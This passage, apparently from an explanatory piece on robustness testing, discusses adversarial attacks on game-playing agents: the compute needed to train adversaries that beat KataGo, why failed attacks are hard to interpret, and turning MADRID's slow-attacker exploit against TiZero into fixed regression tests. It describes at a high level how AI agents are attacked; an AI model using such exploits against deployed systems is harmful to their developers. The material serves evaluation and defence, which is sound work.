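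Such a test also takes little computing. The separately trained adversary needed about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor before it won more than 60% of its games against the repaired KataGo, even at a modest 256 visits. Training the original adversary further against the network of May 2023 took more than 1,100 such days. Running a few hundred stored positions takes a tiny fraction of that, so developers can check for old failures after each update and save adversary training for major releases.

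An unsuccessful attack is also hard to interpret, because the adversary may have been poorly trained. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the adversaries did poorly against the program they had trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these three had probably got stuck during training, since the ninth adversary beat every version of the program. Two versions of an agent can therefore be compared fairly on the same stored positions, but not by their results against different adversaries. For the same reason, Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary. A report that an agent withstood every attack means little unless it includes the computation spent on training the adversaries.

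The two kinds of test work best in sequence. MADRID's slow attacker could become a fixed test in which a scripted forward walks the ball towards three defenders from a dozen angles, and the team passes the test if a player tackles him before he reaches the penalty area. If a later version of TiZero fails, the developers know that its defenders have stopped tackling slow players again. They couldn't learn this from a 2–0 defeat alone, which could also come from a shot into their own goal or from facing a better team.
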